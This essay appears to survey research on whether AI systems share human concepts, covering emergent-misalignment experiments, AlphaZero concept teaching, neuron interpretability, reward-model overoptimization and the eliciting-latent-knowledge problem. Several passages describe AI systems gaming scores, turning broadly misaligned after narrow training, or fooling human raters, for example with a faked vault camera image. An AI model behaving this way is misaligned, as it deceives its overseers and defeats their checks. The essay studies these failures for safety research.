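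A reader suggested that the model might have learned to say unpopular things rather than evil ones, and proposed testing this with advice that a model considers sound but unpopular, such as not simply following your passion when choosing a career. A model trained on unpopular tastes has probably learned to be unpopular if it still gives that advice, and to be bad if it switches to the popular but worse advice. The model might also have inferred that it was playing someone who enjoys provoking people, who would have both bad taste and bad opinions. Each explanation implies a different boundary, and the misalignment rate alone can't distinguish them.

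Part of the effect may be unrelated to values. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated Woodruff's experiment with a small Llama model and found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers, compared with 4.52% after training on harmless toilet humor. They suggest that almost any unusual training may weaken a model's earlier safety training. They also rescored identical answers with different judging models and slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Differences of a few percentage points between studies therefore mean little. The comparison with the security course also failed in Nadaf's model, where insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time.

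"Bad" also does not seem to be a single category inside these models. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce those errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that a model trained on wrong career advice went wrong at very different rates across 44 questions, usually most often on those about safety and harm.

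The models may have taken much of this grouping from stories. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind the effect, and repeatedly found narratives about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that the team generated from the same material did, so the form of the examples matters as well as their subject.

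"Villain" is a human category that models probably learned from people. But storytellers make villains easy to recognize, often by giving them cruelty, contempt and strange tastes together. A polite official who approves an unsafe bridge has none of these traits, so a model that identified harm by looking for them might fail to classify the approval as harmful.

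## Explaining machine categories that people lack

Wang and colleagues named one feature inside GPT-4o "toxic persona". The name is helpful, but a reader may assume that the feature covers exactly what people call toxic. It might also respond to things that nobody would call toxic, or fail to respond to some that are clearly toxic. Familiar words are most likely to mislead when a machine has learned a category that people have never needed.

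### Finding new ideas in a chess program

AlphaZero is a good place to look for categories that people lack because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that strong players lacked and teach them to four of the world's best players.

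The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z. They looked for a list of weights, v, and scored each position by multiplying every number by its weight and adding the results (v · z). Using the record of AlphaZero's search, they required positions in the line of play it chose to score higher than the matching positions in the lines it rejected. If AlphaZero chose a line because it gained space for its pieces, for example, the score should measure something like space. Reversing the comparison finds things that AlphaZero tries to prevent, such as losing a piece.

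A single comparison fits many explanations. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were (2, 5, 1) after the chosen move and (2, 1, 4) after the rejected one. AlphaZero's choice might have depended on the second number being higher or the third being lower. The team therefore used several rejected lines that branched off at different points, and preferred weights that were mostly zero to keep each idea simple.

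They first tried the method on ideas that people had already labeled. For themes from a collection of strategy puzzles, the weights gave the right order in 92% of new comparisons. Strengthening these directions inside the network also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on the same theme, which suggests that the network was using them.

To find more advanced ideas, the team took positions on which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They then tested whether each idea was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher less than 20% of the time on positions that illustrated the idea. The team trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with what it learned from random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate ideas.

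The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from human games. They kept an idea only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would have survived both filters.

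Neither filter involved a person. The student shared its teacher's design, so an idea it learned easily might still be too hard for a human. The novelty filter could detect only what people had played, but a grandmaster may have considered an idea many times without playing it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each of whom has won a world championship of some kind. Each player worked on three or four ideas in three stages, with four puzzles per idea in each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not name the ideas or explain them in words.

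Schut and colleagues reported percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

Every player improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so part of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. The players may also have understood more than their scores suggest, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong. The results are promising, but 11 extra puzzles are too few to show how well people learn such ideas in general.

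One player's score rose from zero to two out of four on puzzles about an idea that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of the first puzzles, the player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle, the player called AlphaZero's plan to advance a pawn protecting its own king "not natural".

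To describe this idea in familiar terms, the team calculated how it related to concepts that people had labeled. The strongest links were with "space" and "recapture". Grandmasters know both concepts well, yet this one had missed all four moves. The two labels describe part of the idea, but they don't explain when AlphaZero gives space or recapture more weight than a safe king or an extra piece.

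One grandmaster did not learn another idea, which was to accept a loss of material to gain space. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed part of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the same player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that this idea may be inherently difficult or may need more examples.

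AlphaZero's ideas may therefore be mostly new ways of weighing old concepts. Schut and colleagues suspect that players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which make them overlook some good moves. If so, AlphaZero has found something about chess that any strong player could use. But some differences probably come from the conditions AlphaZero plays under. It chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, gets no extra reward for winning quickly and can calculate far more than a person. A tired grandmaster who copied one of its slow wins might blunder before finishing.

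### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from puzzles because nobody had words for the ideas. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining such words, either to convey a precise human concept to a machine or to give people a name for one of the machine's concepts.

They point out that chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin", and can combine these with the rest of the language. A useful word must also be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to almost everything and so conveys very little. A complete list of a network's calculations is too specific in the same way, and a statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is closer to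 being too general.

A new word can also keep researchers from assuming that a machine's category matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label it "sentiment" with a small M, for machine, to remind readers that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

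They consider the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts without any help. One of their replies is that models still react to changes that mean nothing to people, such as a single altered word in a prompt. This sensitivity may be temporary, since image classifiers trained at several resolutions already make mistakes that look more sensible to people. Their stronger reply is that as machines become better than people at more tasks, they will probably know things that people don't, which widens the gap. But a machine can also outperform people without new categories, by calculating further with the ones people already use.

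Another objection is that existing words are enough, since people can always describe a new concept at length. Hewitt and colleagues accept this may be possible, but ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Speakers would also lose combinations such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title, that people can't understand AI without them. The convenience still matters a great deal because people can hold only so much in mind at once. Hewitt and colleagues also recognize that naming a concept is only a first step, and that people can learn it only if it is close enough to what they already know.

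In their first experiments, the researchers taught new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. One word stood for varied answers. When Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found the number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time. Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chance of success.

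Another word captured what Gemma rates as a good answer. The researchers had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. A person who asked for a bad recipe would expect too much salt or soggy biscuits. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so its scale of quality apparently runs from enthusiasm to refusal. The difference in its scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

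### Asking a model what a new word means

If a model has learned a new word, it may also be able to explain it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this with a small version of Gemma 3:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, and give it the embedding of an existing word that seems unrelated to the concept.
2. Collect answers that share some property, such as being one sentence long, and pair each with a question that ends "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap.
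3. Adjust only the new embedding until the model gives answers of this kind. Everything else in the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.
4. Ask the model for synonyms of the word or a description of the answers it produces.
5. Put the synonym or description into the prompt in place of the word, and measure whether the model behaves the same way.

The researchers call the last step plug-in evaluation. They trained each word on 700 questions, with three answers to each, and tested it on 100 others. In the table, 0% means the model behaved as usual and 100% means it matched the training examples. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means its answers averaged about two sentences.

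| What the examples shared | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

To produce the longer descriptions, the team gave Gemma a questionnaire about each new word and had Gemini, a more powerful model, summarize the replies. On average, these descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves. This was surprising because Gemma's training had included only examples of the answers and no descriptions of them.

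One surprising synonym that Gemma suggested for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect a model as the new word does, but people see no connection between the two. Similarly, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

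However, some of the odd synonyms may reflect the method more than the model's concepts. The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms seem to describe where the embedding started instead of what it had learned. The starting words also weren't entirely neutral, since asking Gemma for an "accurate" answer already moved its answers 27% of the way to the short examples.

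A description can also pass plug-in evaluation while describing a different category. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word, a string of random characters or a refusal. It scored 127% because such replies are certainly wrong, but they would be useless to a teacher who wanted believable mistakes for a quiz. The test compares categories only on the property it measures. It also doesn't show whether the model truthfully reported how it uses the word.

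Most of these properties already had ordinary names. A harder experiment asked Gemma for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual answer, a property with no everyday English name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used a new word for the property, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. For short answers, the examples did better, at 92% against 74%. Coining a word seems most worthwhile when neither an existing word nor a few examples will work. The new word let the researchers request the property, but a person who reads it still has to learn from Gemma's answers what kind of answer Gemini assigns a high probability.

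### Labels for parts of a network

Researchers also name categories by looking inside a network, as Wang and colleagues did. They usually find the texts that most activate some part of the network, then decide what those texts have in common. People are good at finding common themes, but they sometimes see one where there is none.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares misleading explanations of neural networks to a 2009 demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard statistical methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The scanner measured so many points that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. Several popular methods of explaining neural networks can likewise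 produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random connections. An untrained network has no concept of sentiment, so if a method finds one there, it is not convincing when it finds one in a trained model. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

A real correlation can still mislead. Suppose a unit in a network responds to exclamation marks, and most of the reviews with exclamation marks that a researcher checks are enthusiastic. The researcher could reasonably label the unit "positive sentiment", but it would also respond to an angry review that said "Never again!" To tell whether the unit responds to sentiment or punctuation, the researcher needs angry reviews with exclamation marks and happy ones without them.

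### What single neurons do

Until recently, many researchers thought that a network's individual units, its neurons, were a poor place to look for concepts. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as "not … a natural unit for human understanding" because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

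Several findings from 2026 challenge this view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reported that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that people can understand most neurons directly. Cammarata helped find some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks researchers misread it.

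Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many halves that seem to mix several jobs grew from one idea. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

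Cammarata also trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories rather than packing unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. The casual word "bug" is broad for a similar reason.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on each neuron. Given only a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

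These results are impressive, but the descriptions may fit the center of a neuron's category better than its edge. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and its description correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the description would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, along with 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron. The description "American places" might easily pass a comparison with random text even if the neuron responds only to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues found that they could describe a neuron's activity more precisely when it was strong.

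In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked instead at what each neuron adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model was active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it made the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activated the neuron did not mention John.

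### Understandable but not the same

The "John" neuron has a simple function, but people don't normally use the category of situations in which the next word should be "John", which groups a piece of software with a Gospel. The category is useful for predicting text, and people can understand it as soon as someone explains it. So even if the neuron findings are right about how easy neurons are to describe, they don't imply that machines divide the world as people do.

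The percentages also depend on human judgments about what counts as one concept, as Cammarata acknowledges, and as Tigges and colleagues do too. For example, one model's neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Two readers might disagree about whether this is one theme or three, yet they could predict the neuron's activity equally well. Counting single-meaning neurons therefore cannot show whether a neuron's boundary matches that of a human category.

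"Harmful" allows a more direct comparison, because people can label examples of it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports neurons in open models that generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The models had evidently learned something close to the human category, but the labels provided information about its boundary that the selected neurons did not. This doesn't show that the models lack the human category, because several neurons together might match it better.

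People may also struggle to combine explanations that are individually simple. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to predict each token almost as well as usual. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A person might understand each neuron and still not follow how they produce an answer together. A word for the combined pattern could help if the pattern recurs often enough to be worth naming.

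These language models learned from human writing, so any agreement with human categories is weaker evidence about minds in general than agreement from a system like AlphaZero would be. Their reliance on human writing also limits where researchers can check a label. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one original purpose of looking inside models was to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. A label that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations, much as the label "positive sentiment" fails on an angry review with an exclamation mark.

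## Checking that a category has been understood

The AI in the paperclip story passed its trainer's tests because they contained only cases the trainer had thought of. A better check includes cases that nobody thought of or that a random sample would rarely contain. This table lists checks, from weakest to strongest, for a machine that has learned "weed" from a gardener.

| What the machine and people agree on | What a pass shows | What failure looks like |
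|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | The machine has found roughly the right group of things | It pulls up the roses |
| Boundary cases and typicality | Its boundary is in roughly the right place, and it is unsure where people are | It pulls up wild poppies without hesitation, though half of gardeners would keep them |
| How categories relate to each other | Its mistakes will mostly be near misses | It mistakes the green garden hose for a weed more often than it mistakes a seedling for one |
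| Cases chosen because they score well | A search of the size tested does not find its mistakes | Asked for the garden with the fewest weeds, it plans to pave over the flower beds |
| Cases that appear after a change | The category still works in the new conditions | The gardener starts growing dandelions for salad, and it keeps pulling them up |

### Ordinary cases and boundary cases

Testing a machine on ordinary cases is easy, and it can detect when the machine has learned a very different category. If the cases are chosen at random, the results also give an upper bound on the error rate. A machine that gets all of 1,000 random cases right probably has a true error rate below 0.3%, because a machine with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes. This bound applies only to cases like those in the sample.

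Boundary cases are rare in a random sample, so the tester has to look for them. They may also have no single right answer. If 60% of people call a vessel a cup and 40% call it a bowl, a model that labels it a cup with complete certainty matches the majority, but its output doesn't reflect the disagreement. A fair test compares the model's uncertainty with how people split, or with how long they take to decide. Typicality needs a separate test, since a model can identify birds correctly and still differ from people in how typical it ranks robins and penguins.

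Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used decision times in this way in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They showed 473 people sets of three images and asked which image was the odd one out. For a neural network, the odd one out is the image outside the pair with the most similar embeddings. The researchers compared how long people took over each set with the uncertainty in the networks' choices. When the three images came from broadly different categories, decision time and uncertainty had little or no correlation (−0.01 to 0.18). After the team trained the networks on human-like judgments, the correlations rose to about 0.5.

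### How categories relate to each other

A self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a bus will probably still brake, but one that mistakes a truck for the sky may not. An ordinary test counts each mistake as one error. To tell them apart, the tester needs to know which categories the machine treats as similar.

Muttenthaler and colleagues designed their image sets to test this at several levels. The table shows how often a person or a network chose the same image as most people did. Guessing would match that choice a third of the time.

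| What the images tested | One person | Networks before the extra training | Networks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one class ends and another begins | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |
| Small differences within a category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Relations between broadly different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |

A network can score higher than a person here because individuals often depart from the majority. Before the extra training, the best networks found the edges of classes as well as people did, but even the best one fell short on broad relations. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because their photographs had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. Making a network better at its original task may not help, since *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger image classifiers were more accurate but did not consistently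 agree more with people about similarity.

The extra training started from human judgments about 1,854 objects. The team adjusted a large vision model to imitate these judgments, had it label many new sets of images, and trained the other networks on its labels. This moved the lizards closer to other animals. The networks also improved in 32 of 40 tests where they had to recognize a category from a single example, which suggests they had learned more than how to pass odd-one-out tests. Human-like relations therefore seem both to help a network generalize and to make it easier for people to predict.

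Agreement about similarity still depends on the question asked. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence that people's similarity judgments change with context and can differ depending on which item comes first. For example, a whale is more like a tuna for some purposes and more like a cow for others. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models took no account of context, so passing the test shows agreement only on the kind of comparison people had in mind during it.

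Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, measured relations from a model's uncertainty instead. They started with an existing human-written hierarchy in which, for example, maple and oak both belong to "tree". They then added up the probabilities the model gave to the classes within each broader group. If this removed most of the uncertainty, the model's uncertainty was mainly between classes that people also consider similar.

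Suppose a network gives 60% to one class and 20% to each of two others. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1.37 bits. What remains after moving up a level depends on which classes they were:

| The network's three candidates | Uncertainty between classes | Uncertainty between broader groups |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |
| Shark (60%), whale and dolphin | 1.37 bits | 0.97 bits |
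| Elephant, mushroom and a third unrelated thing | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |

The researchers applied this to a small image classifier with 100 classes in 20 broader groups, which was right 67.7% of the time. In nearly half of its decisions, it was confident of a single class or a single group, and these decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts, and these accounted for half of its mistakes. It had learned some groups well. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, for example, moving from the individual classes to the group "people" removed 74% of its uncertainty.

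The hierarchy itself caused some of the failures. It puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals, but the pictures were only 32 pixels wide and showed little except the animals' similar shapes. The hierarchy also requires every group to have exactly five members, and it splits vehicles into two groups only to meet that requirement. When a machine fails this check, the tester should ask whether the human grouping serves the purpose at hand before retraining it.

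The measure also misses confident mistakes. If a network shown an elephant assigns 99% probability to "mushroom", it has almost no uncertainty at either level, so the method would count the decision as fitting the human hierarchy. Boggust and colleagues assume that a model's confusions reflect what it treats as similar, but a confident mistake involves almost no confusion. The tester therefore has to examine confident mistakes separately.

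Seven specialists tried the method in interviews, three of them on language models. One of the models had to name a musician's profession, and the correct answer was "composer". Its best guess was wrong, but it gave nearly all of its probability to kinds of artist. One specialist suggested that a model in this position should answer with the most specific word it is confident of, which here would have been "artist", a vaguer but correct answer.

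### Cases that a search picks out

All the checks so far use cases that somebody selected without regard to the machine's score, but a machine that chooses among plans may select them by that score. Suppose a classifier with 99.9% accuracy checks a million candidate plans for harm, most of them harmless. It makes 1,000 errors, and 500 of these are harmful plans that it accepts. If the machine picks an accepted plan at random, the chance that the plan is harmful is about 0.05%. If it picks the plan with the highest score, and even one of the 500 outscores every harmless plan, the chance is 100%, even though the classifier's accuracy is the same.

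Random testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. A tester who checks 1,000 of the plans has a 37% chance of finding no errors and only a 0.1% chance of checking the plan that the search would pick.

A search for the highest score can select mistakes, because a plan can score high either by being good or by being overrated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a system that has three possible outputs. Two are ordinary and appear 49% of the time each. The third appears 2% of the time and is worse, but it has an irrelevant feature that the score rewards. Scores still correlate with quality across the system's normal output, so the score looks sound. Once training favors high scores, the system produces the rare output more and more often.

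Researchers call this overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the point where raising the score lowers true quality. How often it happens is an empirical question. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied systems that write N answers to a question, score them with a reward model (a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer) and return the one with the highest score. Let u be an answer's rank by score among everything the system might write, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. The average quality of the returned answer is:

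V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As N grows, the weight N × u^(N−1) becomes more concentrated near the top of the range. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the range 47% of the time. A fault there can therefore spoil nearly half of the results while hardly changing the reward model's average accuracy.

Whether quality eventually falls depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a high score remains good evidence of quality, and choosing from more answers keeps improving the result. If very large errors are more common, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer, and choosing the highest-scoring answer becomes no better than choosing at random. It can become worse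 than random if the reward model makes its largest errors on bad answers, even when those errors follow a bell curve.

Gui and colleagues then looked at 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 answers to choose from. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth by score were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and its success rate was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. Three others did 8 to 17 points worse than random choice.

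This is fairly reassuring about small searches, because the failures were uncommon and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted them almost as well as a close look at the top scores did. It is much weaker evidence about large searches. If a reward model went wrong only on the top-scoring one in 10,000 answers, its success rate when choosing among 32 answers could change by at most 0.32 percentage points, which a test of that size would probably not detect. A search through a million answers would almost always choose one from that faulty top group. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a curve that is still rising will keep rising. Testers need to search through at least as many answers as the system will in use.

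Their tasks also had answers that could be checked by computer or against an answer key. There is no answer key for harm, so someone has to judge the winning plans.

### Why asking people does not settle the matter

The people who use a category are the obvious judges of whether a machine has understood it, but a search that can find a classifier's mistakes can also find theirs. A machine that looks for plans people will say yes to may find one that misleads them. Yudkowsky objected that "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" are further categories the machine has to learn, and this objection applies to the check as much as to the goal. In an example from one of his readers, the machine identifies "me" by a DNA sequence, brain scans and a recorded life history. It then meets another AI, which has simulated vast numbers of beings that fit this description and want only neatly sorted pebbles.

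People can also give a sincere, unpressured answer that is wrong because they lack a fact the machine has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show under each plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate most highly. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it, and people would rate that video highly.

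To predict the fake picture, the AI must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a part of the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple situations, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

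The difficulty is that two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator reports what the AI has worked out. The AI might keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator looks up the diamond's position and gives the phrase that fits. The human simulator reports what a person who watched the video would believe. The two give the same answers if the diamond is visibly safe or a thief takes it in full view. They differ only when the video would fool a person, and then the simulator says the diamond is safe.

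More questions of the same kind cannot separate the simulator from the honest reporter, because people can supply answers only where they already know the truth. When people make mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and so fits the training answers better than the honest reporter does. Extra cameras would help, but a machine that searches for highly rated videos could get high ratings by fooling those too.

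One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* starts from two situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This rules out the pure simulator but does not guarantee honesty, because a reporter's answers could differ for some other reason.

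*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's, which is a form of the pointers problem. The vault is one of the easier cases, because everyone agrees what it means for a diamond to be there. With "harm", an honest reporter could tell people what a plan would do to them, which would be much better than judging from a video. They would still have to decide whether those effects were harm, because people have never drawn that boundary. If a man asks whether his ancestors' ghosts are content, the AI's model contains nothing that the reporter could translate into an answer.

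### After the world or the machine's knowledge changes

A machine can pass every check of whether it understands a category and still misapply that category a year later. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls it "model splintering" when a concept that was clear in one model of the world becomes ambiguous or undefined in a better one.

Armstrong borrows the example of a factory that sorts bleggs from rubes. Suppose that all rubes are smooth red cubes and all bleggs are furry. A machine that has to count rubes could count either red things or smooth things, and with ten rubes in the room it would get ten both ways. If three furry red cubes are then added, counting red things gives thirteen, while counting smooth things still gives ten. Nothing in the machine's training determines which count is right.

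New knowledge can have the same effect without any new objects. In Newton's physics, the mass of a box of hot gas is the sum of the masses of its parts. In Einstein's, the box has slightly more mass because the energy of the moving molecules also counts. Someone who cared about "total mass" would have to say which of the two they meant. Most improvements to a theory don't create this ambiguity. When physicists replaced the simplest gas law with one that allows for the size of the molecules, "pressure" kept its meaning.

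Armstrong defines a concept as splintering if it has several natural extensions in the new model that classify cases that could really occur differently, or if it has no natural extension. De Blanc's method would choose one translation and continue. Armstrong proposes that the machine detect the disagreement, then ask for help or act cautiously. It should also compare each extension with the original training cases, not just its latest version of the concept. Otherwise, if it once chose "red" for convenience, "red" will look like the only natural reading from then on, even though the original cases fitted "smooth" equally well.

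The machine's next step should depend on whether people know the answer. If someone asks a robot to put one toy block on another and it turns the block upside down instead, any onlooker can correct it. If the question is whether a person with a heavily modified brain is happy, people may have no settled answer, and asking more people will not produce one. They have to decide how to extend the concept of happiness, as a court or legislature does with legal concepts.

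The definition relies heavily on the word "natural", and Armstrong admits that it is loose. Every concept would constantly splinter without that word, because someone could always propose extending "red" to every red object except one. But the restriction to natural extensions can make the method miss the categories that cause the most trouble. Only one simple rule fitted the examples given to the household robot that threw away the cracked vase, so the robot would have found no disagreement between natural extensions and no reason to ask.

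Testers therefore need to repeat the earlier checks on the same set of cases after each major change. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a blog post from June 2026, proposes something similar for the theory of natural latents. It criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and trees and rarely discussing anything like friendship or loyalty. The post offers a list of concepts to be used like the small tests that programmers rerun whenever they change their code. The list contains balls and one particular ball, oranges, a container of gas, dogs and one particular dog, monogamy, and consciousness.

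The post reports no results, and its author calls the list only a start. Readers suggested harder entries. One proposed "chair", because chairs may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposed "honesty" and asked whether it is dishonest to set an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home. Most people would say no, perhaps because they don't think of ants as something one communicates with. The reader worried that an AI far more capable than people might come to think of people in the same way, and could then deceive everyone without any change to the concept of honesty it had learned.

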